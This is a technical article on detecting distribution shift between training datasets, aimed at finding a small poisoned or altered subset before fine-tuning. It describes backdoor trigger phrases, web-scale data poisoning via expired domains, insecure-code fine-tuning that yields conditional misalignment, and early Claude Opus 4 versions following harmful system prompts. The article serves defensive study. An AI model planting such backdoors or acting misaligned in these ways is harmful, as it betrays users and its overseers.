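# Detecting distribution shift between training datasets before training, and how small an altered subset can be seen

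## Comparing a candidate dataset with a trusted reference

Before training a model on a new dataset (the candidate), a team can compare it with an older one that it trusts (the reference), usually because earlier models trained on the older data behaved well. If the two differ by more than chance explains, statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the process that produced the data has changed. The change is often harmless, since data from a new year will cover new subjects, but it can also come from an attacker, a broken script or a supplier with new methods.

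Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant, training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Its reference and candidate datasets each hold 100,000 pairs of prompt and answer. In the candidate, 250 pairs (0.25%) have been altered, but nobody at the company knows this or what those pairs have in common. Whether comparing the datasets can reveal the altered pairs depends on how the candidate was made and how those pairs differ from the rest.

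### The mixture model and the terms of testing

Statisticians treat each dataset as a sample. The reference is a sample from a distribution P, a rule that gives every possible example its probability, and the candidate is a sample from a distribution Q. The altered examples come from a third distribution, R, and make up a fraction ε of the candidate:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = ε(R − P). For the company, ε is 0.0025, so the gap between the two datasets is 1/400 of the gap between altered and ordinary examples. If ordinary answers average 200 words and altered ones average 400, answers in the candidate dataset average 200.5 words.

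The density ratio, q(x)/p(x), measures how much more likely an example x is under the candidate distribution than under the reference. In the mixture it equals (1 − ε) + ε·r(x)/p(x). With ε = 0.0025, an example that R never produces has a ratio of 0.9975, while one that is a thousand times likelier under R than under P has a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio is close to 1 almost everywhere and rises only where the altered examples are concentrated. A team has only samples from P and Q, so it has to estimate the ratio.

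A two-sample test computes one number for how far apart the two samples are and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. The threshold has to allow for chance differences, since a word that occurs in 10% of all documents might turn up in 10,000 documents of the reference and 10,100 of the candidate with no change in the source. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test raises an alarm when no change of concern is present (a type-I error). A team that tests a new dataset every week at a rate of 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year. Power is the probability of an alarm when a given change is present, so a test with 80% power misses that change one time in five. A higher threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and power, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

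*Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) calls the company's problem semi-supervised anomaly detection, or novelty detection. The statistician has a pure sample and a second sample that mixes pure data with an arbitrary contaminant. Without any examples of the contaminant, the problem reduces to two-sample testing. A team that already has a few known bad examples can search for similar ones, which is much easier.

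### Kinds of change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For the assistant, the prompt is the input and the answer serves as the label. Because the definition covers the joint distribution, it includes changes in how prompts and answers are paired, which can occur even when each looks ordinary separately.

New inputs are the clearest case. Suppose the company starts selling in Brazil, and the candidate contains Portuguese questions that the reference lacked, with answers of the usual quality. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses the standard term for this, covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not.

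The mix of topics can also change while the content within each topic stays the same, which is prior probability shift if topic is treated as the label. For example, if coding questions rise from 20% to 21% of the data, the mixture model describes the change with ordinary coding questions as R and ε at 1.25%. Even a perfect search for strange documents would miss this shift, because no single example in the candidate is odd.

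An altered subset can also pair familiar prompts with changed answers. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of insecure code. A user asks for help with a script that fetches alerts from a web address, and supplies a template that checks the address against a list of permitted ones. The answer fills in the check with a loose pattern, so an attacker's address passes if it starts like a permitted one. Any programmer might make this request, and the code runs. If 250 of the company's answers were changed in this way, on prompts picked at random, the distribution of prompts would be exactly the same as before, and a comparison restricted to prompts would flag the dataset no more often than its false alarm rate.

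A candidate dataset can also lack a group of examples that the reference contains. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a published safety report) for its Claude Opus 4 model describes one such case. Early versions of the model complied with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, even when these asked for plainly harmful conduct. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, though it did not think this was the sole cause. The mixture equation does not describe a gap like this, because it keeps the density ratio at or above 1 − ε, and the ratio for a missing group is zero. The equation does apply if the two datasets swap roles, so that the reference is a mixture of the candidate's distribution and the missing group. A detector that only scores how unusual the candidate examples are will miss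 the gap, because the missing examples appear only in the reference.

The last kind is the rare trigger phrase. An attacker adds pairs in which an unusual phrase in the prompt goes with an answer of the attacker's choosing, and a model trained on them behaves normally until someone types the phrase. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant this kind of backdoor. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that such a model appears normal in aggregate accuracy tests, because clean test data do not contain the trigger. They study image classifiers, where the trigger is a small patch in the picture, but the same reasoning applies to text. In the company's case, a trigger in 250 pairs would barely change the average length or the mix of topics, but a count of that exact phrase would be 0 in the reference and 250 in the candidate.

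### When the datasets share rows

These distinctions matter little if the candidate is a copy or a revision of the reference, because the team can then match each row with its earlier version and look for differences. This takes little computation with a cryptographic hash, a function such as SHA-256 that turns a file of any size into a short string. Altering a single character yields a different string. The company computes 200,000 hashes, lines them up by row, and finds the 250 that differ. It would find even a single changed pair, because the comparison involves no sampling noise, threshold or question of statistical power. Deleted and added rows have hashes with no match.

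The best-known proposal to protect training data in this way comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, so that each user downloads the images afresh. Anyone can buy a domain name once it expires, and the paper calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of entries. It proposed that the maintainer publish a SHA-256 hash of every image and that the downloading program discard any image whose hash no longer matched. Several maintainers adopted this. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies gave the same advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), and added that a team should abort a training run if its stored database fails a certificate check.

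Checking hashes fully protects against swapped images, but it also rejects images that have only been re-encoded, resized or cropped. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, that someone had downloaded in 2018. When they downloaded the set again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who kept only images with matching hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly two thirds of the images still online. Carlini and colleagues also searched the dataset for domains that had changed both their owners and their images, and found no attack. The closest case was a domain squatter who served advertisements.

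The same problem in the company's data would leave about 62,000 of 100,000 rows flagged, and the 250 altered rows would make up only 0.4% of those. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same under small changes to an image, reduce the harmless mismatches, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that keeps the old perceptual hash. In text, stray spaces and differences in quotation marks or character encoding also cause harmless mismatches. A team can remove these differences before hashing, but an attacker may exploit any difference the team chooses to ignore.

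Exact matching helps even when only some rows match. If 90,000 of the company's 100,000 candidate rows match the reference exactly, those rows are unaltered and can be excluded. The 250 altered rows are then among 10,000 rows instead of 100,000, so the altered fraction that a statistical test must detect rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. The remaining 10,000 rows should be compared with their own earlier versions rather than the whole reference, since the rows that changed may never have been typical of it.

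### When no rows match

Much training data cannot be matched row by row with a reference. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that underlies most open text datasets, collects two to three billion web addresses in each crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) models the web as an urn whose contents keep changing. In each round, the crawler draws part of the urn, some undrawn pages survive, and new pages replace others. Two crawls are therefore partial samples of a population that changed between them. Common Crawl publishes estimates of how much identical content its monthly archives share, and the overlap is of the same order as the 1% error of the estimate. Comparing two crawls by hash would therefore flag nearly all their content as different.

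The difficulty also arises with model-generated text, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 requests at this setting, all with the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The order in which the server adds numbers depends on how many requests it handles at once, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which token is most likely. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed version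 took 42 seconds for a batch that normally took 26.

A team that controls how its data is generated can therefore still compare datasets exactly, provided it also keeps the prompts, the model and any random seeds. If it instead buys data from a supplier, crawls the web or asks people to write new answers, it can only compare the datasets statistically.

### What an early comparison can save, and what it presumes

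Retraining is expensive, and repairs after training tend to be incomplete, as the Claude Opus 4 case shows. Besides the omitted dataset, Anthropic found that about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own experiments had entered the model's pretraining data without the system prompts that explained their fictional setting. Early versions of the model sometimes hallucinated details of that fiction. Staff discovered both mistakes by testing trained models. They needed several kinds of intervention to address the omission, and an extra dataset to address the hallucinations, which it largely but not completely removed. Checking the data against a list of expected fine-tuning datasets might have revealed the omission before training began. The transcripts were numerous and had a distinctive format, so a comparison with an earlier corpus would have had a fair chance of revealing them.

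Another weakness of testing after training is that testers must think of the right test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared well behaved under standard evaluation at every proportion of insecure code. With a system prompt about coding, however, its rate of misaligned answers rose with that proportion, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed a similar pattern. Comparing the datasets doesn't require guessing which prompt will bring out the behaviour.

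This comparison requires a clean reference. Suppose the reference already contains a fraction ε₀ of the altered material. The gap between the two datasets is then (ε − ε₀)(R − P), which is zero if the two fractions are equal. If the company's supplier had put the same 0.25% into last year's data, even a perfect test would find no difference, because the two datasets would have the same distribution.

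The damage done by slight contamination of the reference set depends on the method. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five image-classifier defences that rely on a small set of clean examples by adding bad examples to that set. One detector's catch rate for poisoned images fell from 99.95% to 3.11% with a single poisoned image among its 100 clean ones. With a backdoor-removal method, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when the set was clean and 82% of the time when eight in 1,000 examples were bad. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the defences collapse at less than 1% contamination, but this overstates their results, because another method needed 3% contamination to fail badly, and yet another lost only about nine percentage points of accuracy at 20%.

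Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that contamination has a milder effect on detectors that rank each new example against the reference. Bad examples in the reference usually score high, so a new bad example stands out less. The detector loses power to catch bad examples, but its false alarm rate stays at or below the promised level. This holds when outliers tend to score higher than ordinary data, which an adversary may be able to prevent.

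Teams could inspect the reference by hand, but they might miss the altered examples. Han and colleagues cite a trial in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly changed pixels. If people reviewing text did as badly, an audit of 1,000 examples from a reference with 0.25% contamination would include an average of 2.5 altered examples, and the auditors would miss all of them about 70% of the time.

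## How documents are represented for comparison

When two datasets have no matching rows, a statistical comparison has to count things that recur, and whole documents seldom do. Even two good answers to the same question may not share a single sentence. A team therefore converts each document into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its representation, and runs the test on those numbers.

If φ(x) is the representation of an example x, the represented candidate dataset is still a mixture, with a fraction 1 − ε of its values coming from ordinary examples and a fraction ε from altered ones. The conversion doesn't change ε, but it can make altered examples more similar to ordinary ones. If both produce the same values, no amount of data will reveal the change. A real difference between the representations therefore proves that the datasets differ, but a match proves only that the represented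 features are the same. Keeping every feature makes a small real difference harder to find, because each additional number adds its own chance differences.

### Word counts

The simplest representation of a text is a tally of its words, with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The counts are easy to read, and a rare trigger word stands out. But the tally discards word order, so "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), have the same counts despite their different meanings.

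Counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, restores some of the word order, since "to Florida" occurs only in the first phrase. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word runs, and most of those that occur do so only a few times. Higher criticism, a statistical method for pooling many slight differences, helps with these sparse counts. Counts also depend on exact wording, so if 250 altered answers recommend the same unsafe dose of a drug in 250 different ways, the evidence is spread thinly over many words.

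### Principal components and random projections

Long vectors of counts or pixels are often shortened before testing. Principal component analysis does this by finding the directions along which the data vary most and keeping each document's position along the first few dozen. Any change along the other directions is lost, and a small altered subset has little effect on which directions are kept. For example, if the altered answers lie five standard deviations from the ordinary ones along some direction, most of them are conspicuous along it. But if they make up 0.25% of the data, they raise the variance along that direction by only about 6%. A direction that ranked 400th without them would still rank far too low to be kept.

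A random projection multiplies each vector by a matrix of random numbers chosen without looking at the data. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a benchmark of shift-detection methods, includes a sparse version because it is fast. An attacker who does not know the matrix cannot aim a change at what it discards, but the projection makes every change fainter. Reducing 1,024 numbers to 32 keeps, on average, 1/32 of a shift's squared length, or about 18% of its length. If the noise is equal in all directions, it stays as large as before in each remaining direction.

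### Embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar numbers, so the 250 differently worded answers about the unsafe dose might form a cluster. An embedding loses, or records only faintly, whatever the model's training did not reward.

Embeddings can encode sentiment even when the distances between them barely reflect it. In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) tested eleven embedding models on sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings distinguished favourable from unfavourable sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy. But average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for sentences of the same sentiment than for sentences of opposite sentiment. In the four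 models for which Moghadasi gives the figure, the direction separating the two sentiments accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variance. Moghadasi attributes this to training that pairs texts by topic, which makes praise and criticism of the same film a near-perfect match. If a supplier reversed the sentiment of some reviews, a test based on average distances would barely detect the change, but a classifier trained to separate the two datasets might detect it with enough examples.

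Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a production check meant to catch changes of meaning in rewritten instructions. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.96, far above the 0.60 threshold below which the check raises an alarm, and the check missed all 56 meaning-changing edits. Similarity mostly followed wording, and a reversal may change only one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them. The embeddings did retain some of the meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine configurations gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. These rates are rough because each condition had only ten pairs.

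### Outputs of an existing classifier

A team that already has a classifier for topics or labels can represent each document by the classifier's output, either a single label or one probability per label. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic whose pneumonia classifier flags 0.1% of X-rays for months and then suddenly flags 5%. Because the classifier is fixed, the X-rays must have changed.

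They prove that the mix of predicted labels stays the same if and only if the mix of true labels does, even if the classifier is often wrong. The proof assumes that examples within each label look as they did before, and that every label in the new data also occurred in the old. The classifier's table of errors must also be invertible, which rules out a classifier that cannot tell two labels apart at all. An accurate topic classifier would easily detect a rise in the company's coding questions from 20% to 21%, which is more than five times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). It would miss 250 answers with insecure code because they are still about coding, and this change in content within a label breaks the first condition.

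A version of this problem affects the Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. It compares the means and covariances of features taken from just before the output of an image classifier. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) selected generated faces so that the mix of classes the classifier predicted matched that of real photographs. The classifier has no class for faces, so they matched classes such as "seat belt" and "bow tie". The distance fell by 11.3%, but it fell by only 0.7% with features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They concluded that the faces had not really improved. Repeating a comparison with a representation trained for a different purpose is therefore a useful check on an apparent match.

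### Unchanged prompts with altered answers

Teams also have to choose which part of each example to represent. Embedding only the prompts would save the company computation, but altering the answers would then make an alarm no more likely, whether the change covered the answers to 250 randomly chosen prompts or to all 100,000.

Embedding the answers as well would reveal many alterations, but not all. Suppose half the prompts ask about refunds and half about deliveries, and the attacker swaps 125 refund answers with 125 delivery answers. The candidate still has 50,000 prompts and 50,000 answers on each subject, as the reference does, but 250 prompts now have an answer on the wrong subject. To detect the swap, a representation has to combine each prompt with its answer, for instance by embedding the two as one text. A long prompt can then outweigh a short answer in the embedding.

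### Sparse autoencoder features

As a language model reads, it computes a vector of numbers at every token. These are its activations, which researchers also use to forecast how training will change a model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a much longer vector a, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂

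Here σ is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of a are active. Each entry of a is called a latent. Because few are active at once, a latent often corresponds to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. The match is imperfect, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that one feature may be split across several latents or absorbed into a more specific one.

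Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use these latents to compare datasets. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every document, and an SAE with 65,536 latents processes the reader's activations. For each latent, they keep only its highest activation anywhere in the document, which erases where and how often it was active. They then apply a frequency-difference rule:

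1. For each latent, compute the share of documents in each dataset in which it is active on at least one token.
2. Subtract one share from the other, and keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences above three percentage points.
3. Have a language model label each latent from examples where it is and is not active, then condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses about how the datasets differ.

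The SAE representation preserves some properties that embeddings miss. When Jiang and colleagues searched for answers in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, the SAE returned a text that repeated itself, while ordinary embeddings returned one about loops.

It can also link prompts to answers. In 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open model, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answer. This happened because a set of mathematics answers contained the words "I hope it is correct", which the trained model had also learned to produce. A language model asked to find correlations in the data had missed this pattern. Jiang and colleagues found it within a single dataset, but counting such pairs in both the reference and the candidate would expose the swapped refund and delivery answers.

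The SAE representation omits any property of a document that has no latent. Jiang and colleagues planted texts on subjects such as Croatian, but a smaller SAE with about 16,000 latents often had no latent for these subjects and recovered none of the planted patterns. Even for the large SAE, they found labels for only 61,521 latents, possibly because Goodfire, the company that released it, had removed many harmful features. If so, the gap would hinder a search for harmful alterations.

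Jiang and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known differences. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones, and the method had to identify each tone. In the other, it had to identify the genre that set a group of film descriptions apart from 500 others. GPT-5 gave 1 point for a correct description and half a point for a related one. The SAE averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on genres. As a baseline, GPT-5 received both datasets and described the main difference in a sentence, which scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres. The SAE was allowed its top five latents, which if anything favoured it. The differences were also as large as possible, since they affected every document in a set.

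*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tested rarer differences between sets of images. For example, one set of dog photographs might include some dogs with surfboards and the other some dogs with motorcycles. These made up between 5% and 50% of the photographs. Descriptions from the paper's SAE method had an average similarity of 0.55 to the right answer, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, which captions a random sample of images. The SAE method took about one hour and VisDiff took 5.4, and rarer differences did not reliably lower the SAE method's score. Adding a density-ratio model, which picks out the most distinctive images for captioning, helped cover concepts without a latent and raised the score to 0.68. On over a million images, with differences as small as about 1%, the SAE method alone scored 0.41. Every test contained a real difference, so none of these scores measures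 false alarms.

### Sparse autoencoders against language models

The main advantage that Jiang and colleagues claim for SAEs is that they use fewer tokens. To compare Grok-4 and two other models with a group of leading models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods that relied on language models alone used 25.3 and 27.5 million. In simpler comparisons, the SAE method used about half as many tokens as the alternatives. Its hypotheses also described larger differences on average.

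*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the language-model method and found it more evenly matched with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the improved method, a language model lists the differences between two answers to the same prompt, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. On held-out prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The SAE tended to find details of wording and format. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it found more pipe and hyphen characters where the language-model method found more tables. Only the language-model method detected that one model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning. Neither method detected another model's hidden assumption that the user was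 female, which hardly ever showed in its answers.

Kempf and colleagues compared model outputs rather than training datasets. They had two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, so differences in subject matter cancelled out. Reference and candidate datasets with different prompts can't be paired this way, so the result may not carry over to them. The cost figures from Jiang and colleagues also come from model outputs and may not carry over to training datasets either.

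### A feature in 0.25% of documents

A feature present only in the company's 250 altered pairs can raise a latent's frequency by at most 0.25 percentage points, a twelfth of the cut-off Jiang and colleagues used. Their cut-off suits small datasets. With 1,000 documents on each side and a latent active in 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. With 100,000 on each side it is 0.13 points, so the company can use a much lower cut-off. Whether a lower cut-off is enough to detect the altered pairs depends on how often the latent is active in ordinary documents. The table assumes the latent is active in all 250 altered pairs.

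| Share of ordinary documents with the latent active | Rise in the candidate (points) | Standard error (points) | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.250 | 0.014 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.248 | 0.044 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.134 | 1.7 |

A rise of 5.6 standard errors would stand out even among 65,536 latents, but a rise of 1.7 would not, because about 3,000 latents could rise at least that much by chance. The frequency difference can therefore reveal a feature at 0.25% if the feature is rare in ordinary data and has a latent of its own. If the feature is split evenly across five latents, each active in 1% of ordinary documents, each latent's frequency rises by only about one standard error.

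Detecting a small altered subset is harder for a language model that reads only a sample, because the sample may contain no altered examples. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with images in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*. In their method, a vision-language model looks at 20 images from each set and proposes ten differences, repeating this three times. A second model then scores every proposal on the full sets. When they diluted both sets with other images, accuracy held up until the added images made up about half of each set, then fell rapidly. No method was reliable at very low concentrations. They point out that real cases can be extremely sparse. In one driving dataset, for example, 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

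If the company used the same procedure, the model would read 60 candidate examples, with a 14% chance that they included at least one altered pair. The second stage could not recover a difference the first stage missed, because it only scores differences the first stage proposed. Language models can also report a difference that does not exist. When Truetsch and colleagues completely shuffled their two sets together, a model that proposed and ranked differences in one step still named the original difference 35% of the time.

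Reading the whole dataset avoids the sampling problem. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an auditing model that inspected a few examples had trouble finding a small harmful subset in a larger dataset, but succeeded once it had summaries of the whole dataset, built up in stages. At 300 tokens a pair, one pass over the company's candidate dataset would take 30 million tokens, slightly more than any comparison by Jiang and colleagues used.

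## Estimating the density ratio between two datasets

Comparing datasets one feature at a time works poorly when altered examples differ slightly in many features at once. The density ratio combines the whole representation into one number per example. Writing p, q and r for the densities of P, Q and R, and w for the ratio, the mixture gives

w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = 1 − ε + ε·r(x)/p(x)

The ratio w(x) is always at least 1 − ε, which is 0.9975 in the company's case, and has no upper limit. The probability that a candidate example is altered is 1 − (1 − ε)/w(x), so an example with a ratio of 2 is about as likely to be altered as not.

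### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose the company represents each answer by a single score. The ordinary answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 250 altered answers' scores follow a narrower bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. A plot of the candidate's scores has its main peak at 0 and a second peak near 4, about half a percent as high. The table shows how many examples to expect in each range of scores.

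| Score | Reference examples | Candidate examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 97,725 | 97,481 | 0.9975 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,140 | 2,140 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 112 | 145 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 20 | 105 | 5.2 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 2.8 | 88 | 31 |
| Above 4.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 118 |

The ratio is almost exactly 1 below a score of 3, where more than 99% of both datasets lie, and then climbs steeply. It is hardest to estimate where it is largest, because the reference has few examples there. Between scores of 3.5 and 4, the reference count averages 20 but often falls anywhere from 15 to 25, so the estimated ratio could easily be 4 or 7. Above 4.5, there is a 71% chance that the reference has no examples, which would make the ratio of counts infinite.

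### Dividing two density estimates

The most obvious method is to estimate q and p separately and divide. The table does this with bins, and a kernel density estimate does it more smoothly by placing a small bell curve on every example and averaging the curves. The team chooses the width of the curves by minimising the average of −log p̂(x) over examples left out of the estimate p̂. *Learning to Benchmark* (Noshad, Xu and Hero, 2019) uses a simpler version that counts the examples from each dataset within a fixed distance of x, divides one count by the other, and corrects for dataset size. This is the same as dividing two kernel density estimates with flat kernels.

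Dividing one estimated density by the other works well in one dimension but badly in many. Splitting each of 32 numbers into ten bins would make 10³² cells, nearly all of them empty. Dividing also magnifies any error in p̂ where p is small, which is where altered examples are easiest to distinguish. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested several methods in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, using 100 reference and 1,000 candidate examples from two bell-shaped distributions with centres one standard deviation apart. As they raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 20, the error from dividing densities rose sharply. Methods that estimate the ratio directly had smaller errors if their kernel widths suited the data.

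### Matching moments or Kullback–Leibler divergence

Direct methods rely on the identity w(x)p(x) = q(x), which means that weighting the reference by the true ratio turns it into the candidate. Kernel mean matching looks for one weight per reference example, so that weighted averages over the reference equal plain averages over the candidate. If K(x, ·) is a bell curve centred on x, the method chooses weights to

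minimise ‖average of K(x, ·) over the candidate − weighted average of K(x, ·) over the reference‖²

This yields weights only for the reference examples, so the company would get no ratio for its 250 altered answers, which are all in the candidate. The company also could not tune the kernel width by checking predictions on held-out examples.

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in the same paper, produces a function that applies to any example. It models the ratio as ŵ(x) = Σ αₗK(x, cₗ), a sum of bell curves centred on examples cₗ from the candidate, with coefficients αₗ that cannot be negative. Then ŵ(x)p(x) is an estimate of q(x), and KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This divergence is the average, over the candidate distribution, of the logarithm of q(x)/(ŵ(x)p(x)). Only the part with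 ŵ depends on the coefficients, so the task becomes

maximise the average of log ŵ(x) over the candidate, with the average of ŵ(x) over the reference fixed at 1

Without the constraint, multiplying ŵ by a large constant would raise the score indefinitely.

Sugiyama and colleagues draw at most 100 centres at random from the candidate to keep the computation fast. This is risky for the company because there is a 78% chance that none of the 100 is an altered answer. In a representation with many dimensions, the model may then have no curve near the altered answers, so it could not rise there. Using several thousand centres would avoid this.

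### Least squares

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, keep the sum of bell curves but minimise squared error. Writing E_p and E_q for averages over the two distributions, they start from ½E_p[(ŵ − w)²]. Multiplying out the square gives ½E_p[ŵ²] − E_p[ŵw] plus a constant. The middle term contains the unknown w, but since w(x)p(x) = q(x), it equals E_q[ŵ], which the candidate sample can estimate. The method, unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), therefore chooses the coefficients to

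minimise ½(average of ŵ² over the reference) − (average of ŵ over the candidate) + (λ/2)Σαₗ²

The last term penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets its strength. Solving one system of linear equations gives the coefficients, α = (H + λI)⁻¹h. The matrix H holds the average of each product of two bell curves over the reference, and h holds the average of each curve over the candidate. uLSIF then sets any negative coefficients to zero. A similar formula gives the error on each left-out example, so tuning takes little computation. In a test by Kanamori and colleagues, uLSIF was about as accurate as logistic classification and about five times faster, including tuning.

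### Logistic classification

The fourth method trains a domain classifier. The team pools the two datasets, labels each example by its source, and fits a model c(x) for the probability that x came from the candidate. The fitting minimises the logistic loss:

minimise −Σ log c(x) over the candidate − Σ log(1 − c(x)) over the reference

Bayes' rule connects c to the ratio. With n_cand candidate examples and n_ref reference examples in the pool, the density of candidate examples at x is proportional to n_cand·q(x), and that of reference examples to n_ref·p(x). The true probability is therefore

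c(x) = n_cand·q(x) / (n_cand·q(x) + n_ref·p(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves n_cand·q(x)/(n_ref·p(x)). Multiplying by n_ref/n_cand gives the ratio:

w(x) = (n_ref/n_cand)·c(x)/(1 − c(x))

In the worked example, the correct probability is 0.4994 for an ordinary answer with a score of 0, and 0.94 for an answer with a score of 4. The classifier's overall accuracy can also serve as a test statistic without converting anything to ratios.

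KLIEP, least squares and logistic classification have different objectives, but all three return the ratio of counts if the model has a separate free value for each bin in the table and no penalty. In practice their results differ because they smooth across neighbouring examples and penalise errors in different ways.

### Choices in training

A flexible model can memorise which dataset each example came from, so a team should compute ratios only for examples the model was not trained on. It can do this by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) shows that when two samples share no values, a flexible model can lower some common training losses without limit by driving its estimates to extremes. The usual remedy is early stopping, which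 ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. But this can end training before the model finds a small subset, because finding it barely lowers the loss. In the worked example, a perfect classifier has an average loss of 0.6926, while one that ignores the bump has a loss of 0.6931.

Regularisation, which includes the penalty λ, makes the estimate more stable but can erase the bump. If uLSIF uses just two bins, for scores below and above 3.5, the estimate for the upper bin is 10 without a penalty. With λ = 0.01 it falls to 0.23, because the bump has too few examples to contribute much to the objective. The estimate for the lower bin hardly changes. Cross-validation selected a larger penalty, λ = 0.09, in an illustration by Kanamori and colleagues with 200 reference and 1,000 candidate examples. Some regularisation is still necessary. Sugiyama and colleagues found unregularised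 logistic classification clearly less accurate than KLIEP, but when Kanamori and colleagues repeated the comparison with regularisation, logistic classification was among the best methods.

Kernel width involves a similar trade-off. In the same illustration, a width of 0.1 made the estimated ratio too spiky and a width of 1.0 smoothed it too much, while cross-validation selected 0.3. But the same width applies to the whole dataset, and the best width on average may be too wide for a tight cluster of 250 answers.

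The factor n_ref/n_cand matters when the datasets differ in size. With 900,000 reference examples and 100,000 candidate examples, an ordinary example has a probability of about 0.1, and omitting the factor would give an estimated ratio of 0.11 instead of 1. If the team trains on balanced batches, however, the factor is 1, because the probabilities reflect the mix the classifier was trained on. Discarding reference examples to equalise the sizes is a poor choice here, because the larger reference set would have about 25 examples with scores between 4 and 4.5 instead of 2.8, making the ratio there much more precise.

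Finally, the formula requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all examples given a probability of 0.7, about 70% come from the candidate. Neural networks are often overconfident. A team can correct this by fitting an increasing function from the classifier's scores to the observed shares in held-out data, but the correction is rough where data is scarce. If the company set aside a tenth of its data for this, about 23 candidate examples and two reference examples in that set would score above 3.5. Calibration also cannot help if the classifier gives altered and ordinary answers the same score.

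### Two checks on a fitted ratio

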